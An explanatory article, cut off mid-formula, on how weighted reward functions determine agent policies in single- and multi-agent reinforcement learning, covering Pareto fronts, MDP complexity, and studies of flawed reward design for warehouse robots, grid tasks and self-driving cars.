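# How reward weights shape behaviour in multi-agent systems, and why the result has to be tested

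## Rewards, weights and policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the outcome, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring a larger total. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way at the same time in a shared environment, such as robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction or trading programs in a market. A designer supplies the scoring rule and often writes it as a weighted sum, with points for progress and deductions for accidents. The weights are quick to write down, but it is harder to predict what a group of agents will do after training on them, and how much harder depends on what is being predicted.

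For example, three robots in a small warehouse might carry shelves of ordered goods to a packing station. The operator wants many deliveries and no accidents, so the designer gives points for each delivery and deducts points whenever two robots come too close.

### One robot learns

Suppose at first that two of the robots stand still and only one learns. At each time step, the warehouse has a *state*, which includes where the robots stand, which way they face, what they carry and which shelves are on order. The learning robot then takes an *action*. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a simulator, the Multi-Robot Warehouse, with four actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, and load or unload a shelf. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and the rule may involve chance. In this simulator a robot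 observes only the three-by-three square of cells around it, so its policy has to rely on a small part of the state.

After each step the reward function gives the robot a number. In the weighted form that number is

$$r = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k$$

where each $f$ is a reward term, a quantity that the designer can measure at that step, and each $w$ is the weight that multiplies it. For the warehouse, $f_1$ could be the number of deliveries in the step and $f_2$ the number of near-collisions, with $w_1$ positive and $w_2$ negative.

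Real reward functions tend to have more terms than that. Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, trained two mobile robots in simulation to collect finished parts from two machines and take them to a drop-off area, and then ran the result on physical robots. They used these values:

| Event or condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Robot delivers a part | 30 |
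| Robot collects a part | 15 |
| Robot gets closer to a machine or to the drop-off area | progress × 20 |
| New collision | −25 |
| Collision continues | −1 per step |
| Robot carries nothing while finished parts wait | −0.1 × waiting parts ÷ number of machines |
| Time passes | −0.01 |

Their collision count includes near-misses, because it goes up when a circle around the robot, 50 cm in radius, overlaps the circle around another object. *Multi-Agent Target Assignment and Path Finding for Intelligent Warehouse* (2024) applies the same idea more simply, deducting 2 points when one robot comes within a set distance of another.

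The effect of a weight depends on how large its term gets. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) combines a distance term with penalties for robots that are stuck and for robots that have no feasible path. The penalty weights have to match the size of the distance summed over all robots, so they should grow with the map, because paths are longer in a large warehouse. In the experiments, smaller weights slowed learning, and extremely large ones brought little extra benefit. A penalty weight chosen for one warehouse may therefore be badly wrong for another, even if the designer's priorities are the same.

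Training does not aim at a high reward in any single step. It aims at a high *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish), with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. Abdalwhab and colleagues used 0.99. With that value, 30 points for a delivery 100 steps ahead count as about 11 points now, while a new collision in the present step costs the full 25. Judging by the weights alone, a delivery outweighs a collision. In the return the order flips once the delivery lies more than 18 steps ahead, which in their simulation is less than a second. (This ignores all the other terms, so it is an illustration of discounting and no forecast of what their robots do.)

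Discounting by 0.99 gives the same expected total reward as not discounting at all in an environment that has a 1 per cent chance of shutting down after every step. Such an environment lasts 100 steps on average, or five seconds of simulated time for these robots. The discount factor therefore helps define a good policy just as much as the weights do.

Put together, these pieces form a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of one agent that makes decisions over time. It consists of

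- a set of states and a set of actions;
- a probability for each possible starting state;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, with a discount factor for adding up its values.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, what comes next does not depend on the earlier history. The expected return of a policy is its average return over all chance outcomes, and a policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return. A finite, discounted problem of this kind always has at least one optimal policy, and if it has several, they all have the same expected return.

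### The other robots learn too

When all three robots learn, the model becomes a *stochastic game*, which differs from the Markov decision process in two ways. First, the next state depends on the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, a_2, a_3)$. For example, whether one robot gets through a narrow aisle depends on whether another has just entered from the far end. Second, each robot $i$ has its own reward function $R_i(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, so there are three returns to maximise instead of one. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) uses this model for agents that have to find paths across a grid, and adds a rule for what each agent can observe.

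With separate reward functions, designers also have to choose who gets the points, which a list of weights may not show. In the warehouse scenario of *JaxRobotarium* (2025), a software package for training multi-robot policies and running them on real robots, the team as a whole earns 1 point for each package it loads and 3 for each it delivers. Abdalwhab and colleagues apply their penalty for waiting parts only to a robot with nothing on board, so two robots on the same factory floor can receive different rewards at the same moment from one set of weights.

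The problem also grows quickly with the number of agents. The smallest version of the Multi-Robot Warehouse is a grid of 10 by 11 cells. Not counting the shelves, one robot with four possible headings has at most 440 placements on the grid, two robots have at most 193,600, and four have at most about 37 billion. With four actions each, four robots have 256 joint actions at every step.

If all robots but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining robot can treat the others as part of its environment, so it again faces a single-agent problem. An optimal policy for that problem is a *best response* to the others' policies. During training, though, the others' policies change, and a best response to the policies they had an hour ago may be a poor one now. The policies of all the robots taken together are called a joint policy. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if each robot's policy is a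 best response to the rest, and one game can have several such equilibria.

### Why designers add terms

The simplest reward for a warehouse has one term, for deliveries. The Multi-Robot Warehouse uses such a reward, giving 1 point for bringing a requested shelf to its goal. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) calls this a "very sparse reward signal". An untrained robot acts more or less at random. To earn its first point, it must happen to find a requested shelf, load it, and carry it to the goal along the corridors, because a loaded robot cannot pass under other shelves. Until then every attempt scores zero, so the learning algorithm cannot distinguish promising attempts from hopeless ones. A larger grid or a shorter order list makes a chance delivery even less likely. Learning is harder with several agents, as Abboud and Gal point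 out, because each agent's surroundings keep changing while the others adjust their policies.

Designers therefore add terms that reward intermediate steps, a practice called *reward shaping*. In its additive form, the new reward is $R' = R + F$, where $R$ is the original reward and $F$ is the shaping term. In the table above, the points for collecting a part and for getting closer to a machine are shaping terms. Reward shaping is widespread and mostly informal. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 per cent reported designing their latest reward function by trial and error.

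The extra points can change which policy is optimal. Booth and colleagues worked with a small grid that has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Points for not being thirsty speed up learning, since drinking is a necessary step towards eating. But suppose the designer makes them so generous that a hungry agent with its thirst quenched earns at least as much per step as a fed one. The optimal policy is then to walk to the water and go on drinking. (For a single agent, potential-based shaping, in which the added reward is the discounted change in a score assigned to states, avoids this.)

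### Objective, reward, optimal policy, trained policy

The drinking agent shows why four things need separate names. The *intended objective* is what the designer wants. The *reward function* is the rule the designer writes down. The *optimal policy* is the policy with the highest expected return under that rule, with the environment and any other agents' policies held fixed. The *trained policy* is what a particular training run produces. People often speak as if these were one thing, and with luck they nearly are.

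The objective and the reward function can differ on purpose. *JaxRobotarium* gives collisions in its warehouse a weight of 0, but the same settings switch on a barrier function, which filters the robots' movement commands and presumably prevents collisions in place of a penalty. More often the difference is an accident. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) observes that designers write a reward with certain training situations in mind and check that it leads to the right behaviour there, but the agent then meets situations that nobody had thought of. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence about the objective, interpreted in the context of the training situations.

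Measuring the objective separately takes some care too. Abdalwhab and colleagues judge their robots by parts collected, parts delivered, collisions and how busy the machines are, and none of these is the return. They noticed that robots can collide less simply by delivering less, and so they added a safety score,

$$\frac{1}{1 + C/(P_c + P_d)}$$

where $C$ is the number of collisions and $P_c$ and $P_d$ are the parts collected and delivered. This helps, though only up to a point. Any team with no collisions gets the perfect score of 1, including a team that moves a single part in the whole episode, so the score means something only next to the delivery count.

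Even when each term in a reward function looks sensible by itself, the optimal policy can also miss the objective. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to design a reward function for the food-and-water grid and train the best agent they could. Although the problem was small, for 53 per cent of the experts the optimal policy under their reward function departed significantly from what they had intended. The experts had typically judged how good each situation was compared with the others, whereas a learning algorithm adds up the rewards over time.

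A trained policy may fall short of the optimal one because of the learning process. Under identical conditions, Abdalwhab and colleagues trained three versions of one multi-agent algorithm that differ in how the neural network processes the robots' observations. In episodes where the machines could produce at most four parts, the three versions averaged 1.62, 2.77 and 3.34 deliveries over seven training runs each. The last version also collected the most reward, so the other two earned less than was possible. Someone who saw only the weakest robots might have blamed the reward weights for a shortcoming of the learning.

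### What "cannot be known in advance" can mean

The claim that nobody can know in advance which behaviour a weighted reward will favour in a multi-agent system has three readings, and it can be true on one and false on another. All three concern optimal policies, and a trained policy may differ from any of these.

- *The optimal policy cannot be read off the weights.* This reading applies to one agent and to several alike.
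- *The optimal policy cannot be computed at acceptable cost.* For one agent this applies when the problem is large or its workings are partly unknown (in small, fully known problems standard algorithms do compute the optimum), and with several agents a problem reaches that size much sooner.
- *There is no single optimal policy to know.* This applies to several agents with separate rewards, for which, in Abboud and Gal's words, learning "lacks a global notion of optimality", and it does not apply to one agent, whose optimal policies all have the same expected return.

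## How weights determine the optimal policy of a single agent

For a single agent, a short formula shows what a list of weights leaves out. Take any policy, run it for many episodes, and add up each reward term separately, with the usual discounting. The average result for term $i$ is the policy's *expected discounted total* of that term:

$$\mu_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t f_i(t)\right]$$

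Here $\pi$ is the policy, $f_i(t)$ is the value of the term at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance. The policy's expected return is then

$$V(\pi) = w_1\mu_1(\pi) + w_2\mu_2(\pi) + \dots + w_k\mu_k(\pi) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}(\pi)$$

which is the dot product of the weights and the totals. This works because the weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside both the sum over time and the average. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the derivation in one line, with the weighted-sum form of the reward taken from Abbeel and Ng (2004) among others. The form is less restrictive than it looks, since a term can be any function of the state, however complicated.

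The designer chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$. The totals $\boldsymbol{\mu}(\pi)$ depend on the policy, the discount factor and how the environment responds to actions, so no one can work out the optimal policy from the weights alone.

The formula also shows that multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal, because it multiplies every policy's return by that number and so preserves their ranking. A reward of 1 per delivery and −2 per near-collision has the same optimal policies as one of 10 and −20. Training can still go differently, because learning algorithms may be sensitive to the size of the numbers. An optimal policy is therefore never enough to identify a single set of weights. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this "reward ambiguity" and treats it as the core difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring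 a reward function from observed behaviour.

### Ranges and switching points

Suppose that the one learning robot in the warehouse can follow only three policies, and that the reward is the number of deliveries minus $w$ times the number of near-collisions. Fixing the weight of a delivery at 1 loses nothing, since only the ratio matters. The averages per shift, ignoring discounting within the shift, are:

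| Policy | Deliveries | Near-collisions | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 10 − 4w |
| Careful | 8 | 1 | 8 − w |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast policy earns more than the careful one when $10 - 4w > 8 - w$, or $w < 2/3$. The careful policy earns more than the parked one when $w$ is below 8. Fast is therefore optimal below 2/3, careful between 2/3 and 8, and parked above 8. Fast and parked tie at $w = 2.5$, but careful earns 5.5 there, so the tie doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

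Each threshold is an exchange rate between deliveries and near-collisions. Switching from the careful policy to the fast one adds 2 deliveries and 3 near-collisions, which increases the total reward only if the penalty for a near-collision is less than two thirds of the reward for a delivery. If a designer sets $w = 9$ to give safety a high priority, the optimal policy is to stand still, because $w$ is above the threshold of 8. That threshold depends on what the careful policy achieves in this particular warehouse, so it can't be found from the reward function alone.

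Each policy's return is a straight line when plotted against $w$, and the best available return follows the upper edge of these lines. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes this edge as convex and made of straight pieces. The slope of each piece is minus the optimal policy's number of near-collisions. Because the edge is convex, it can only get flatter as $w$ increases, so a heavier penalty never increases the optimal policy's near-collisions. But the reduction is not proportional to the increase in $w$. Raising $w$ from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts near-collisions from 4 to 1, while raising it from 0.7 to 7.9 changes nothing. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that an engineer who wants to double a power system's average output cannot simply double the weight on output.

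A real robot has far more than three policies. With 440 possible placements and four actions, the number of deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state) has 265 digits. That number is still finite, so there are still finitely many straight pieces. With more than two terms, the ranges become regions in the space of weights, separated by flat boundaries.

At a boundary, the return changes smoothly but the behaviour jumps. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses this for single-agent problems in general, with language models as the main application. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the best achievable return from any state changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. The policy has no such limit and can switch completely wherever two actions are tied. In the warehouse, the best return is about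 7.33 both just below and just above $w = 2/3$, but as $w$ rises past that value, deliveries drop from 10 to 8 and near-collisions from 4 to 1. A designer who tried many values of $w$ and recorded only the return could easily miss the switch.

Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for choosing at random, removes the jumps. Suppose the robot picks fast or careful at the start of each shift and earns a bonus equal to the entropy of that choice. It would then pick fast 55 per cent of the time at $w = 0.6$ and 48 per cent at $w = 0.7$, so its behaviour changes gradually. However, the robot often follows the worse of the two policies.

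The boundaries themselves move when the environment changes. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) illustrates this with an agent on a treadmill. If the agent is much faster than the belt, a slightly faster belt makes no difference to the optimal policy, but if it is only barely faster, the same change flips the policy. Likewise, if wider aisles reduced the fast policy's near-collisions from 4 to 3, the first threshold would rise from 2/3 to 1. With $w$ left at 0.8, the optimal policy would change from careful to fast. (More capable agents can cross a threshold too, and in a group the thresholds also depend on what the other agents do.)

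Performance appears to vary unevenly with the weights. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate policy on each of about 100 random weightings for Walker2d, a simulated walking task with three objectives. The performance surface had numerous local peaks, so a designer who improves the weights in small steps can get stuck on a poor one. Some of the unevenness, however, may come from training runs that fell short of the optimal policy.

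### Policies that no weighting selects

A fourth policy, *brisk*, makes 9 deliveries and has 2.75 near-collisions per shift. None of the others beats it on both counts, because fast has more near-collisions, and careful and parked make fewer deliveries. An operator might well prefer it. Its return is $9 - 2.75w$, which exceeds the fast policy's only if $w$ is above 0.8 and the careful policy's only if $w$ is below about 0.57. No weight satisfies both conditions, so brisk is never optimal. It comes closest at $w = 2/3$, where it earns 7.17 against 7.33 for both fast and careful.

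The reason is easier to see on a chart with deliveries on the horizontal axis and near-collisions on the vertical axis, where the best corner is at the bottom right. All points with the same return lie on a straight line, and $w$ sets its slope. Sliding the line towards the bottom right raises the return, so the optimal policy is the last one the line touches. That policy is always a corner of the *convex hull*, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points (if two corners tie, the line touches the whole edge between them last). The edge from careful to fast passes through 9 deliveries and 2.5 near-collisions. Brisk also makes 9 deliveries but has 2.75 near-collisions, which puts it just inside the hull, so at any slope the line passes brisk before it reaches at least one of careful and fast. With 2.25 near-collisions, brisk would have been a corner, and optimal for $w$ between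 about 0.57 and 0.8.

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*. All four warehouse policies are on the front, but a weighted sum can select only three of them. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives a similar example in which one mining site yields only one mineral, another yields only a second mineral, and a third yields some of both but less overall. An owner with clients for both minerals may prefer the third site, but a weighted sum cannot express that preference because no pair of prices would make the site the most valuable.

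This conclusion holds only if policies cannot be random. If the robot tosses a coin before each shift and works fast on heads and carefully on tails, it averages 9 deliveries and 2.5 near-collisions, which is better than brisk. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that if policies may be random, every policy on the front is optimal for some weights. At $w = 2/3$, however, the coin-tossing policy ties with fast, careful and every other mixture of the two, so an algorithm that maximises the weighted sum may return any of them.

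Random choice can also be unacceptable in itself. Hayes and colleagues mention medical treatment, where patients would probably object to medicines chosen at random. They also distinguish people who care about average results from people who care about each single outcome. An operator who wants few near-collisions in every shift gains little from a coin flip, since half the shifts would still average 4. A robot that alternated between fast and careful shifts would avoid the randomness, but half its shifts would still have that average.

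*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) shows the gap in an experiment on Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The experiment uses a version whose front bends inwards. Learning with weighted sums had difficulty finding the policies in the inward part, but Pareto Q-learning, which keeps the objectives separate while it learns, found most of them.

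### Keeping the terms separate

Multi-objective reinforcement learning works with the totals directly. Its basic model differs from a standard Markov decision process only in that the reward is a list of numbers, one per objective, which the agent does not have to add up before learning starts.

Hayes and colleagues argue for this approach by criticising the usual trial-and-error tuning of weights. An engineer who tunes this way tries only a few of the possible weightings and may miss much better policies. The engineer also ends up making trade-offs that someone else should make, such as the government responsible for a reservoir. As evidence, Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, a vehicle part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second compared several ways of combining the two aims and found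 better policies than the first.

The alternative is to compute a *coverage set*, a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every weighting the user might have. In the warehouse, fast, careful and parked form such a set for weighted sums. The operator can compare their outcomes (10 and 4, 8 and 1, and 0 and 0) and choose one without specifying $w$. If priorities change, the operator can switch policies instead of retraining the robot.

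There are infinitely many weightings, so it is not obvious that a finite number of runs can cover them. Optimistic Linear Support, a method that *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) describes, chooses weights one after another and calls an ordinary single-objective learner for each. On the first three policies it would go like this:

1. Solve with all the weight on deliveries, which gives fast, and with all the weight on near-collisions, which gives parked.
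2. Find the weight at which these two tie, $w = 2.5$, and solve there. The answer is careful.
3. Find the new ties, at 2/3 and 8, and solve at both. Neither run turns up anything better, so the set is complete.

Five runs cover every possible $w$ if each run finds the optimum. They would not find Brisk, because the method still relies on weighted sums. Newer work tries to avoid separate runs. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses one network that takes the user's preferences as an input.

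A designer who wants a policy like brisk has two other tools, the first of which is a constraint. If the designer asks for as many deliveries as possible with at most 3 near-collisions per shift on average, brisk is the best of the four policies. If the robot may randomise, it can do better still by working fast in two thirds of the shifts and carefully in the rest, which averages 9.33 deliveries and exactly 3 near-collisions per shift. Operators may also find a limit easier to state than a penalty per near-collision.

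The other tool is a non-linear objective. The Tchebycheff function (also spelled Chebyshev) measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and scores the policy by the largest result. If the ideal is 10 deliveries and no near-collisions, and a missing delivery counts double, brisk's largest weighted shortfall is 2.75, against 4 for fast, 4 for careful and 20 for parked, so brisk is the best policy. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some setting of this function (the full version adds a small term to break ties).

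However, such a score is not additive. The score of the totals can be quite different from the sum of the scores of single steps. Standard algorithms rely on additive rewards, and without that property the best action may depend on what the agent has already collected. In the Deep-Sea Treasure experiment, the Chebyshev function did much better than weighted sums in the inward part of the front, but it still missed some of the policies there.

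### Computing the optimum in advance

In the warehouse example, each policy's totals were given. If the environment is small and the designer knows its transition function, a computer can find the optimal policy exactly, without trial and error. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) describes the main methods.

*Value iteration*, a form of dynamic programming, starts with a guess at the value of every state, meaning the best expected return from there on. It then improves all the guesses at once:

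$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_n(s')\big]$$

For each action, value iteration adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, then keeps the highest total. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 690 sweeps make the error a thousand times smaller. For one robot with 440 placements and four actions, a sweep takes fewer than 800,000 multiplications, so the full calculation takes seconds on a laptop.

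*Policy iteration* starts with a policy instead. It computes the policy's exact value by solving one linear equation per state, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until no switch helps.

*Linear programming* maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. In one version, the unknowns are visit counts, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The constraints express conservation of flow, since an agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives. The return is again a dot product, now of rewards and visit counts. A cap on near-collisions adds one more linear constraint, so this method suits the constrained problems above.

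The optimal policy for problems like this one can therefore be computed in advance. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that when the agent observes the full state, algorithms can solve the problem in polynomial time. This means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so it does not grow explosively with the number of states. The same paper shows that running many processors in parallel most likely cannot speed up the general case dramatically. The time bounds that Littman and colleagues had in 1995 still depended on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. Ye later removed that dependence for policy iteration with a fixed discount factor, as *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) reports.

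"Size" here means the length of a table that lists every state, as Littman and colleagues stress, and such tables quickly become enormous. Suppose the robot's state also records which of 30 shelves are on order. Adding these 30 yes-or-no entries to the description multiplies the number of states by about a billion, from 440 to some 470 billion. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* shows that, for systems with very compact descriptions, no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. If a state includes a continuous quantity, such as the water level in a reservoir, there are infinitely many states and the designer has to approximate.

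All three methods also need the transition function. A designer who has only a physical robot, or a simulator too complicated to write out as a table, can estimate a policy's totals by running the policy, but this is already a trial. If the transition function is slightly wrong, the methods give an exact answer to a slightly different problem. This does no harm when the weights are far from a threshold, but near one it can produce the wrong policy.

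Partial observation is the worst obstacle. The robots in the Multi-Robot Warehouse see only nine cells, so the best action can depend on everything a robot has seen so far, and the number of possible histories multiplies with every step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes a polynomial-time solution even less likely than for NP-complete problems. Even unlimited computing before the robot starts work would most likely not help, because choosing good actions during the shift would still be too slow. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reports that when the task has no end date, finding an optimal policy, or even one guaranteed to be close to optimal, is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every such problem. These results describe the hardest cases, and a particular warehouse may be much easier. Littman and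 colleagues cite experiments on fully observed problems that found many easy ones among extraordinarily hard ones.

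## What can be told from a reward function before training

If a problem is small and fully known, a designer can compute the optimal policy and check whether it is the intended one. In a larger problem, the designer can take a single *trajectory*, the record of what happens in one episode, and add up its rewards using only the reward function and the discount factor. Both methods have exposed faulty reward functions, including many that experts wrote.

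### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues watched experts design rewards for the food-and-water grid, where the agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry but cannot eat while it is thirsty. It becomes hungry again on any step when it does not eat. At every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

The 30 participants came from four US research universities, and 17 of them were PhD students. All had used reinforcement learning in research, worked on its methods or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function had four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. Participants trained at least three agents and talked through their reasoning as they worked. The ten best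 submissions earned a $10 bonus. The first 12 people worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

A submitted reward had to work wherever the food and water were. To test it, Booth and colleagues used value iteration to compute the optimal policy under the participant's reward and discount factor, so that a badly chosen learning algorithm could not affect the result. They ran this policy for 100 episodes and counted the steps on which the agent was fed. If the count matched that of the optimal policy for the plain objective, the reward was valid for that layout. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83 per cent) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47 per cent) were valid when they were in opposite corners. The simulator drew a new layout for each training run, so a participant who happened to get easy layouts could have seen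 several good agents without any sign of a problem.

In the recordings, 83 per cent of the participants ranked how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over an episode.

A reward of 1 for each step in which the agent is fed, and 0 otherwise, matches the task's objective exactly, and every algorithm available to the participants could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of the participants added other rewards or penalties.

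### Why the agent stays at the water

One participant submitted these four numbers:

| | Not thirsty | Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | 1.0 | −0.35 |
| Hungry | 0.3 | −1.0 |

This reward ranks the states reasonably. The best state has the highest number and the worst has the lowest, and the participant explained that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. But the optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

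A simplified calculation shows why. In the 4 × 4 grid, food and water can be nine steps apart. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.3 per step. An agent that goes to eat does the following:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eats until it becomes thirsty | about 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
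| Walks back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Whole trip | 28 | 0.13 on average | 3.7 |

The trip yields less than half as much reward per step as staying put, so the agent never leaves. The calculation ignores discounting and assumes that the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food. That assumption overstates the trip's reward, because the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is only $0.9^9$, or 39 per cent. If the agent turns back whenever it becomes thirsty before reaching the food, the average reward for the trip drops below zero.

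A ranking of states by reward does not show how long the agent can remain in each one. The agent can collect 0.3 per step for the whole episode, but 1.0 per step for only about ten steps before it has to make a journey that greatly reduces its reward. The −0.35 for being fed and thirsty hardly matters, because a thirsty agent cannot eat and is hungry again one step later.

The distance between food and water matters as much as the reward values. Another participant chose −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for hungry and not thirsty, 0.5 for fed and thirsty, and 1.0 for fed and not thirsty. Staying at the water then earns 0.5 per step. With the food three steps away, the simplified trip averages 0.71 per step, so it is worth making. With the food nine steps away, it averages about 0.50, the same as staying, and the risk of thirst on the way out makes staying the better choice. Booth and colleagues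 found this reward function valid when food and water were in adjacent corners and invalid when they were in opposite ones. The same participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry and not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but could not tell from this whether 0.5 was too high.

The study covers one artificial task, and most participants were students who had an hour for it. Professional designers have more time, but they also must set more than four numbers and can rarely compute the optimal policy to check their work.

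### Two checks by hand

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. Several are questions for the designer, such as whether the reward omits an important outcome or counts the same outcome twice. Two are calculations the designer can do before training.

In the simpler calculation, the designer picks two trajectories that people would rank the same way, works out the return of each, and checks that the better one has the higher return. With a penalty of 9 per near-collision, the warehouse robot earns −1 for the careful shift and 0 for the parked shift, so an operator who prefers the careful shift would know that the penalty is wrong.

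The other calculation deals with risk. Take three trajectories: a bad one $A$, a safe one $B$ and a good one $C$. The safe one is usually what happens if the agent does nothing. Now suppose that acting leads to $C$ with probability $p$ and to $A$ otherwise. Acting and doing nothing have the same expected return when

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

where $G$ is the return. The $p$ that solves this equation is the *indifference point*. Above it, the reward favours acting. The designer can compare it with the risk that people would accept.

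Suppose a self-driving car gets 10 for a successful trip, −20 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If $p$ is the chance of a successful trip, driving and parking have the same expected reward when $0 = 10p - 20(1-p)$, which gives $p = 2/3$. Driving is therefore worthwhile at any chance of success above two thirds, even if almost one trip in three ends in a crash. Comparing the outcomes in pairs would not have exposed this, because success, parking and crashing are in the right order. To make driving worthwhile only when fewer than one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash, the designer would have to set the crash reward to −9,990, a number few people would guess by thinking about how bad a crash is compared with a successful trip.

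### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals. They examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten had described its reward and task completely, so they usually had help from the original researchers.

Seven of these ten reward functions give a higher estimated return to a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. The returns could not be estimated for one of the ten. The crash can easily get the higher return when a function rewards progress along the way, because the car may gain more before the crash than it loses by crashing.

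The two remaining reward functions failed the risk check. To make the results easier to interpret, Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into kilometres per collision. In the example above, a $p$ of 2/3 means two successful trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one collision every 25 km. They also used US accident statistics to estimate the collision rate of drivers aged 16 to 17 who are over the legal alcohol limit. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as these teenagers before staying parked became the better option.

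The comparison with drunk teenagers is rough. It rests on police-reported collisions and on an estimate that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing video game, where the standards of real roads don't apply. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all the publications used it in training. But with a gap of 2,000 times, the comparison could be far off and the conclusion would still hold.

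One argument for making these rewards lenient is that an untrained car crashes constantly, so under a realistic penalty it would soon learn not to move and would never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. Whether a penalty reduces crashes or stops the car from driving at all depends on how well it already drives, so no single weight suits the whole of training. They suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small penalty that grows to its true value as the car improves. On this view, a lenient penalty is acceptable as a temporary training aid but does not reflect how people want a car to drive on the road.

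At least 13 of the 19 publications in the review also used rewards that encourage a way of driving instead of its results. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and others penalised every lane change. Such habits usually go with good driving, but there are exceptions. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one of the publications, Jaritz and colleagues reported that their racing cars did not take the best path, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle of the track.

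### Scoring the agreement

A single pair of trajectories gives a yes or a no. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn many such comparisons into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or says which is better in each of several pairs. The reward function ranks the same trajectories by return. The coefficient then measures how well the two rankings agree:

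$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

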